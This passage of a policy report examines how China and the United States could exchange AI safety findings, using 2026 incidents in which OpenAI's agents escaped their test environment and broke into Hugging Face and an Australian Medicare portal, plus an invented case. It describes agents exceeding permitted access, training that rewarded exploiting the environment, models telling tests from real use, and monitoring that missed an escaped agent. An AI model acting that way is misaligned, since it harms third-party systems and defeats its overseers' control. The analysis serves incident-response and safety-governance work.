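Two existing Chinese institutions would at least partly fit Triolo's description. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has technical staff, tests models and has contacts at the 22 companies that signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments. If Beijing made it the technical desk for the channel, CAICT would have a clear official purpose for sending a company's finding abroad, which it now lacks.

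Even after the appointment, CAICT might learn of an emergency only once the Cyberspace Administration, which receives reports of serious network incidents, had decided to tell it. The companies might also be more guarded with CAICT if they knew their information could reach Washington. A written rule on when CAICT needs a company's consent would help, though the government would be unlikely to wait for consent in a real emergency.

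CnAISDA, the network of research institutions that represents China to foreign safety institutes, is less suited to running the channel. An emergency contact has to answer at night and reach a decision-maker within minutes, which is hard without dedicated staff. Because several of its members test models, CnAISDA would be better suited to the other half of the dialogue, the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence might have to stay out of technical sessions because it is on the US Entity List.

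Neither government has publicly given CAICT or CnAISDA a role in the channel. Beijing could just as easily choose the Cyberspace Administration or a new office. If it did, CAICT and CnAISDA would still be useful for explaining a notice to Chinese developers, but American officials would have no reason to call them first.

### The network of safety institutes

The safety institutes offer a slower route with more technical expertise. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name matched changes to the names of national institutes. Britain's is now the AI Security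 Institute, and the US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The network's members have mainly worked on how to test models. For the 2024 meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how differences in method affected the results. A second exercise examined models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. A third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

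This work would make findings easier to share, because a British institute can act on a Singaporean result more quickly if both measure the same thing in the same way. But the network does not provide emergency response. Its published exercises took months and dealt with models that were already available, whereas a warning about an unreleased model may lose most of its value within days.

China has not joined the network, although CnAISDA could now represent it. Before admitting China, the members would have to consider whether American officials would share test methods with an institution linked to the Chinese state. They might also find it hard to choose one institution as the Chinese member, since CnAISDA combines eight institutions but has no authority over them.

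Contact outside the network is easier, as the Beijing academy's work with Singapore and the Shanghai laboratory's use of British testing software show. But these contacts are mostly between researchers, and none is known to include an agreement on sharing confidential findings.

Singapore and Britain look like the most practical intermediaries. Both belong to the network and have some working contact with Chinese institutions, and the British institute also tests American companies' models. A Chinese researcher who could not write to OpenAI might be able to tell the British institute that a class of attack deserved attention. China's restrictions on sending undisclosed vulnerabilities abroad would still apply, because they cover foreign governments as well as companies.

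A new declaration has made the intermediaries' position a little harder. On 15 November, Britain and Singapore joined the United States and seven other countries in pledging to protect AI supply chains. Six of the ten signatories are also founding members of the institutes' network. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the sensitive technologies they promise to protect include "knowledge" that could give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The declaration does not name China, and a warning about a flaw would rarely give anyone such an advantage. Still, a British official who wanted to send technical details to Beijing would now also have to check the declaration.

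Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" in AI. China could make the same complaint about the network of safety institutes.

### The 2025 Action Plan

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for sharing information worldwide about AI safety threats and for developing emergency responses. It places these next to risk testing, evidently because a warning is of little use unless someone has tested for the danger and someone else is ready to act. The plan does not specify who would send or receive the information or how they would keep it confidential.

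Little has visibly come of China's proposal. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to found a year later, concentrates on training and infrastructure instead. CAICT has acknowledged that Chinese companies also have no common platform for sharing such information among themselves. China can still propose international sharing without one, but other countries will reasonably ask how Chinese companies would supply the information.

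Chinese officials still prefer a global arrangement. Guo Jiakun said after the September summit that the United Nations should have a central role in AI governance. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". After Trump's speech at APEC, Washington is very unlikely to join such a system soon. The bilateral channel is therefore the closest thing to a follow-up that both governments have accepted, although it is much smaller than what the Action Plan proposed and leaves out every other country.

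### How far the channel can grow

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in dialogue as a way to build confidence and understand the risks.

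Events in November mostly support him. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce between the countries expires on 10 January. The Shenzhen meeting ended without any published detail on the channel.

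Bessent's remarks show how little trust there is. On 20 November he claimed that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. That claim is hard to reconcile with the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. His remarks also suggest that an American official might treat a Chinese notice as an admission of guilt and use it in the next argument about export controls. That risk gives Chinese officials, who will have noticed the remarks, a reason to send as few notices as possible.

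Others expect less at first but are more hopeful about what could follow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Triolo believes an incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense.

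The strongest point in the talks' favour is that they survived the chip rule. Beijing objected to the rule but still received Trump warmly, and it promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. Both governments seem to be keeping chips separate from the AI talks, as Bessent did when he left chips out of his September proposal. A channel also costs little, and it avoids Trump's main objection to regulation because it does not require either country to slow its own developers.

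But an existing channel can still fail when needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials who know each other and have practised on minor cases are more likely to answer, which is a good argument for starting with small incidents, even ones well below Chan's threshold.

McGuire is probably right about what the governments will exchange over the next year or so. Neither is likely to send the other a working jailbreak or the results of tests on an unreleased model. The more hopeful specialists may be right that a basic alert service can last. It could improve quite a lot without any new political agreement if the governments each named a technical contact, agreed on a one-page form and sent a test message. As of early December, neither has announced taking any of these steps.

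## What could be exchanged, and one incident followed through each route

A named contact and a one-page form would be enough to pass some findings between China and the United States, but not the technical detail that developers need to protect their own models. Even a simple notice between allied countries can be slow. OpenAI took 84 days to email the Australian agency whose health data portal its agent had entered in June 2026.

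### What each kind of finding is good for

The simplest finding to exchange is a notice that an AI agent has entered someone else's systems. If the notice includes when the agent entered, which network addresses it used and whether it is still running, the recipient can search its logs, shut the agent out and replace stolen passwords. These facts reveal very little about how the developer built the model. They lose much of their value within days, because the agent may still be active and a victim that discovers the intrusion on its own may blame the wrong party.

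Evaluation methods help the recipient test its own models for dangerous abilities or tendencies. They stay useful for months, so the parties have time to negotiate an exchange, and scientists already discuss general methods in public. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now distinguish between tests and real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. China nominated a member of the report's expert panel, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among its senior advisers.

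A description of a failure explains why a model behaved badly without giving anyone the means to repeat it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An attacker learns almost nothing from this finding, but any developer that trains agents can use it to check its own reward signals for the same mistake.

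Working exploits are different because anyone who receives one can use it to attack. The owner of the flawed software needs one to reproduce the problem and confirm the repair, but few others do. In both of its incidents, OpenAI reported the flaw to the party responsible for the software. It told the software's maker about the flaw that let its agents out of their test environment, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* describes, and it told the Australian government about the vulnerability that its agent had found in the health portal.

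Details of a dangerous capability, such as a transcript in which a model helps someone design a pathogen, are the hardest to share. They would let another developer test for the same ability, but they may contain the dangerous instructions themselves, and they show how advanced an unreleased model is. A short warning that omits these details is often enough for other developers to start testing.

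### What rivals can work on safely

The closest study of where to draw these lines is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). It covers four risks of joint work on AI safety: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways; help the rival catch up or move ahead; expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid; or give someone an opening to do damage, for example by planting a hidden back door in shared software.

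Bucknall and colleagues then apply these questions to four areas of work. They find cooperation easier on verification, meaning technical ways to confirm a claim about a model or a data centre, and on protocols, meaning agreed procedures and good practice. They find it harder on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations, but don't advise rivals to avoid them.

Protocols are easier because the parties mostly write down what all of them already know. This area includes standards for AI incidents, so Chinese and American specialists could agree on what counts as an incident, which facts a notice should contain and who should get it, without revealing anything about a particular model. The contents of a real notice could still raise all four questions.

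Most of the risk in sharing evaluations comes from elicitation, the methods a tester uses to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Testers found the instruction valuable, but it also made models markedly better at many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. A Chinese laboratory that received an American company's elicitation methods might therefore improve its model as well as its tests. Sharing a set of test questions carries less of this risk, particularly if the questions concern false or biased answers rather than cyberattacks. Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model than in evaluating the model itself. After the incidents of 2026, those systems may be the most useful subject for exchange, since a developer whose monitoring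 missed an escaped agent can explain what it missed without describing the model's best abilities.

These judgements concern planned research, and the study reaches them by reasoning through each area, without testing them on actual exchanges. The parties can choose a harmless subject for a joint standard, but they have much less control over what an incident involves, such as which system an agent breaks into.

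Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety offers some precedent for exchanges between rivals. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides gained from avoiding an accident and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) also cites US–Soviet work on preventing unintended detonations as evidence that strategic rivals can cooperate. The comparison works best for descriptions of failures and simple safeguards. It is weaker for other kinds of information because governments owned the nuclear weapons and could decide what to disclose about them, whereas most AI findings belong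 to companies.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which builds partly on Bucknall's work, uses the civilian example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. It compares AI developers to them and argues that a few well-known accidents anywhere can stop everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. The comparison fits failed tests less well, because a developer may be the only party that knows about one, whereas nobody can hide an airliner crash.

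### Four objections to exchange

Some people object that sharing findings will reveal what a model can do or help attackers. This objection is close to decisive for working exploits and detailed capability results, at least in any exchange with many recipients. An exploit should go to the owner of the flawed product, and a capability result should normally be shared as a short warning. The objection is weak for a notice. A notice that an agent broke into a well-defended company reveals that the agent is good at hacking, but the victim would have seen that in its logs anyway.

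Another worry is that a rival will send false or selective reports. The Hugging Face case shows that this can happen without geopolitical rivalry. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An OpenAI team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May. The limit may have been practical, since many of the important events fell within that week, but it kept the outside analysts from examining the earlier period, when OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

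The amount of detail published can also depend on who is embarrassed. In late July, Hugging Face, the victim, published an extensive technical account, while OpenAI, the developer, published only a short list, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published much more in August.

This problem is more serious when the recipient can't check the finding. A company can compare a notice with its own logs or run an exploit against its own software. If a Chinese developer reports a failure in an open-weight model, foreign researchers can download the model and try to reproduce the failure. They can't do this for an unreleased model, so they would have to take a claim about one almost entirely on trust. They would have to do the same with a claim about intent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What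 to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A Chinese victim of the same agents would have had less reason to believe this.

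Recipients should also expect honest mistakes. Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported access to limited internal datasets and to credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts how the fuller account of 27 July added findings about customer content, and how later edits corrected the stated length of the attack and the role of third parties. A rival government could easily mistake corrections like these for signs of a cover-up. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline that assumes a finished investigation will produce unreliable reports. A first notice that separates what the sender knows from what it is still checking would reduce the problem, and the sender could follow it with updates.

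The third objection is that CAICT and the members of CnAISDA answer to the Chinese state. An American developer should assume that Chinese officials can read anything it sends to either body. No confidentiality agreement would remove that risk. The risk is serious for an exploit, which a security service could use before anyone repaired the flaw, but it hardly matters for a notice of an intrusion, which officials also need to know about. A Chinese developer could reasonably make a similar assumption about the American side, where developers brief their government voluntarily and several want its contracts.

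The commercial objection is the hardest to answer, because a company is often better off staying silent. A developer that reports an intrusion risks bad publicity, lawsuits and even criminal charges. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia's inquiry into the health portal would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The Singapore Consensus argues that incidents hurt everybody. That is true, but a company takes on the risks of reporting alone and gets only part of the benefit.

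A developer is much more likely to succeed in hiding a near miss inside its laboratory than an incident whose victim is likely to find out, so near misses are probably the findings that will most often go unreported in a purely voluntary exchange. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes near misses in the sharing it recommends. It ranks work on such sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and finds that developers now learn these lessons in isolation and share them inconsistently, if at all.

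There are signs that reports can encourage more reports. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack may have prompted the companies to look for such incidents, or made it easier to admit what they already knew.

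The companies' interests also overlap, despite their rivalry. Hugging Face, an American company, was investigating an American developer's agents. It tried to analyse the attack logs with two Anthropic models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. If Z.ai had known of a serious flaw in GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have wanted to know about it.

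### Two incidents from 2026

The Hugging Face attack and the Australian intrusion give a rough measure of how quickly such findings spread when they don't have to pass between hostile countries. The days in brackets are counted from the first known entry.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim learns of the intrusion | By 16 July, on its own (within 5 days) | 11 September, from OpenAI's email (85) |
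| OpenAI connects the intrusion to its agents | 20 July (9) | By 12 August (55) |
| OpenAI first notifies the victim of its role | About 20 July (9) | 10 September (84) |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10) | 24 September (98) |
| OpenAI gives a detailed account | 26 August, in public (46) | 22 September, in a private briefing (96) |

OpenAI had warnings before the first incident, including what its team saw in May and an alert in June that did not lead it to stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal server, and OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw the agents had used. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct what followed. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had already reported to law enforcement, but it did not know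 who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents were responsible.

Four days later OpenAI wrote again. Its investigators had found that the agents had some Hugging Face credentials, and it asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then understood that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Each had half of the evidence, and this routine request let them combine it. If the developer had been Chinese, it and the American victim might never have had that conversation.

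OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and promised a technical report in the coming weeks. The 37-page report appeared on 26 August, and METR and Redwood's analysis ran to 91 pages. Other developers therefore waited more than six weeks after the attack for most of the lessons. OpenAI may have told fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum earlier, but neither OpenAI nor the Forum has said so publicly.

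In Australia the agent had been researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The usual count of 84 days to the email of 10 September therefore becomes 83 when both dates are in the same time zone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the case through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

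The delay had several causes. OpenAI's security team took nearly eight weeks to discover the case, which it documented by 12 August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the agency, Services Australia, 29 days later. It used an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only on 19 September, nine days after the email.

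OpenAI published six other incident reports on 16 September without mentioning this one. Its reporting framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, with an initial notice to follow as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The security chief of Services Australia, the victim, also planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. Such caution is reasonable while a flaw is unfixed, but in the meantime other developers can't learn from the case.

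Information moved much faster between OpenAI and Hugging Face, both American companies, than between OpenAI and the government of Australia, a US ally. This was mainly because Hugging Face had caught the agents itself. The Australian government hadn't detected them, and nobody there was looking for a message from an AI developer.

### An invented case: a Chinese agent enters an American company

The following incident and both companies are invented. Lanhe is a Chinese AI developer that has signed the alliance's safety commitments and is not on the Entity List. On a Monday, its engineers read the logs of a programming test and discover that an agent left the test environment the previous Friday. It used a leaked password to enter the servers of Norwell, an American software company, and copied some configuration files. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The engineers stop the test, but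 they don't yet know whether the agent entered anyone else's systems.

Lanhe could simply write to Norwell. Chinese reporting rules probably don't oblige Lanhe to tell the authorities about a few copied files. They also leave it fairly free to give Norwell the time of entry, the addresses and the stolen password, because none of these is a flaw in a product. If the agent got out through an unrepaired flaw in the testing software, however, China's vulnerability regulation would restrict what Lanhe may send abroad about that flaw.

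This is the shortest route and the one most likely to help Norwell. Lanhe's lawyers may still advise against it, because an email admitting to a break-in could lead to prosecution in the United States. They will also remember Alibaba Cloud's suspension, so Lanhe will probably tell a ministry before it tells Norwell. If Norwell's security inbox works like the one in Canberra, the message will wait. Even if everything goes well, other developers won't learn anything from the exchange.

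### Through the AI Industry Alliance to the Frontier Model Forum

Lanhe's head of safety has to act first, by calling CAICT. The alliance's commitments permit the call but don't clearly require it. Because CAICT is a ministry's think tank, she may well describe the escape but leave out anything that makes Lanhe look careless, such as an alert that its staff ignored. Other developers would probably have learned most from that alert.

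CAICT's staff would then have to decide whether to warn the other 21 signatories and whether to tell anyone abroad. They have no published procedure for either. Before writing to the Frontier Model Forum, they would want Lanhe's consent and probably MIIT's. Lanhe would object to being named, and MIIT would object to any mention of the undisclosed flaw. The message might then say only, in a sentence or two, that a Chinese developer's agent had escaped during a programming test and entered a foreign company.

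The Forum's staff would be free to read the message, and it would fit their agreed scope. But their sharing agreement covers only findings from member firms, and they have named no one to receive a warning from China. If they passed it on anyway, safety teams at six large developers might check their own test environments.

Even if this route worked, it would inform developers but not Norwell, the victim. Norwell doesn't belong to the Forum, and by then the message would no longer contain its name. In practice, the finding would most likely stop at CAICT, which has no stated authority to send it abroad.

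### Through CnAISDA to a safety institute

No known member of CnAISDA is a company, so Lanhe would have to approach one of the member institutions or rely on CAICT to do so. Lanhe has no duty to contact any of them. Contact would most likely start through a personal connection, perhaps a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory who used to work with someone at Lanhe.

The laboratory could add test results, which CAICT's message would lack. If Lanhe had openly released an earlier version of the model, the laboratory's researchers could build a similar test, see whether the agent escaped again and describe the conditions under which it did. This would take days or weeks, but it would give a foreign institute a result it could repeat, so the institute would depend less on Lanhe's word.

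Somebody at the laboratory or at Tsinghua would next have to get approval to send the result to Britain's AI Security Institute, with no published procedure to follow. Without a confidentiality agreement, they would probably write a summary they wouldn't mind seeing published. It would leave out the time of entry, the addresses and the companies' names, but it would keep more of the explanation of why the agent left its test than a report sent by any other route to a foreign institution.

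The British institute would understand the message. It tests American developers' models, so it could suggest that those developers run the same test. Telling Norwell would be harder, because the institute would first have to identify the company the agent had entered and then reach it through American officials.

Australia's experience suggests that a safety institute isn't the natural place to send an urgent warning. On the ninth day, a minister's representative asked by text message about the country's AI Safety Institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". Services Australia had not consulted the institute by then. In China, the finding would probably stop at the approval stage. If it got through, it would arrive as research, too late for Norwell but still useful to developers.

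### Through a ministry to the incident channel

This route requires Lanhe to report to the government. The Cyberspace Administration takes reports of serious network incidents, and MIIT takes reports of flaws in a company's own products, but this case doesn't clearly fit either category. Lanhe could report voluntarily to both, but if officials then classified the report as secret, Lanhe might no longer be free to use the other routes. A company that also wanted to warn Norwell directly would therefore have to consider whom to contact first.

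The officials who received the report would have to decide that it was a diplomatic matter and find the office that runs the channel, which neither government has named. They would also have to judge whether the incident was serious enough. Specialists suggested triggers to VOA, and the incident would meet Paul Triolo's (unauthorised access by an agent) but not Kyle Chan's (serious physical or economic harm).

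US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the US and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Lanhe's case roughly fits that description. China would probably say that an agent from a Chinese company had entered an American network, that the company had stopped it and that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Diplomats would leave out the cause, which they might not understand and would have little reason to explain.

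Washington would want evidence for that last claim. If the notice included Norwell's name, the time of entry and the addresses, American investigators could compare them with Norwell's logs within hours. A match would show that Beijing had disclosed details a spy would normally hide, which is fairly good evidence of honesty, though not proof that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Disclosing those details would do Lanhe little harm.

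An American official would then have to reach Norwell. That should take less than the nine days Australia's news took to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, since this news would start near the top, but only if somebody in the Treasury or another department knew whom to call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before it is needed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. For now the finding would stop at a ministry in Beijing, because the channel has not opened. A senior Chinese official could still telephone an American one, as both governments do in other emergencies, but seems very unlikely to do so over a few configuration files.

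### The same incident in reverse

Suppose that Calder, a fictional American developer and member of the Frontier Model Forum, finds that its agent has entered a health statistics portal run by a Chinese province. Apart from the victim, the incident is the same as the Australian one.

Calder could email the portal's operator. American law would allow a short notice with the time and addresses, though Calder would probably need a licence to send repair advice if a company on the Entity List ran the system. The practical obstacles might be worse. Calder's staff may not know which office runs the portal, and an official there could easily mistake an English message from an unknown American company for a fraud, given that Services Australia's inbox also received hoaxes.

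Through the Forum, Calder could quickly describe the failure to its fellow members, with legal protection under the existing agreement. This is the only step in either direction for which a private arrangement already works. The other American developers could then check their agents within days. But the Forum has no stated authority to send a member's finding to CAICT, so Chinese developers, whose agents may have the same fault, would hear nothing until Calder published.

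Calder could also tell Britain's institute, which has some working contact with Chinese researchers. The institute could send the Shanghai laboratory a general description of the failure with little difficulty. It would be much more careful with details of a weakness in a Chinese government system, and the laboratory would be an odd recipient for them.

The last route is through the US government. Calder's contact with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary, so an official there would learn of the intrusion only if Calder chose to report it. The official would then have to persuade colleagues to warn Beijing, and some of them might prefer to keep quiet about a flaw in a Chinese government network because an intelligence agency could use it. If they agreed to send a notice, they would probably confirm the intrusion without describing the flaw, so the operator would know that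 an agent had entered but not how to keep the next one out.

Meanwhile, the Chinese side might find out on its own. If the operator noticed the intrusion and thought it serious enough to report, Chinese rules would give it at most four hours to do so. Its report might describe an attack from an American AI company's network on a government health system. OpenAI took 29 days after documenting the Australian case to write its email. If Calder took as long, officials in Beijing could spend a month deciding how to respond to an attack that nobody had ordered.

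The table shows where each route stands in early December 2026.

| Route | Who must act | Duty or permission | Detail likely to be lost | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanhe directly to Norwell | Lanhe | No clear duty; basic facts probably permitted | How the agent escaped | At Norwell, so other developers hear nothing |
| AI Industry Alliance to the Forum | Lanhe, CAICT, then the Forum's staff | No clear duty to tell CAICT; no stated authority to send it abroad | Names, times, logs and Lanhe's own mistakes | At CAICT |
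| CnAISDA to Britain's institute | Lanhe, a member institution, then the institute | No duty; the approving authority is unknown | The facts Norwell needs to respond | At the approval stage in China |
| Ministry to the incident channel | Lanhe, a ministry, then the channel's office | Duty only if the damage is serious enough | The technical cause | At the ministry, because the channel isn't open |
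| Calder directly to the portal | Calder | Short notice lawful; repair advice may need a licence | Repair advice, if the operator is on the Entity List | Possibly in an unread inbox |
| The Forum to CAICT | Calder, then the Forum's staff | Sharing with members permitted; no stated authority to send it to China | Everything, for Chinese developers | At the Forum |
| Britain's institute to the Shanghai laboratory | Calder, then the institute | Voluntary; a general description is probably permitted | The portal's weakness | At the laboratory, which doesn't run the portal |
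| US government to the incident channel | Calder, then federal officials | Voluntary | The flaw in the portal | In Washington, because the channel isn't open |
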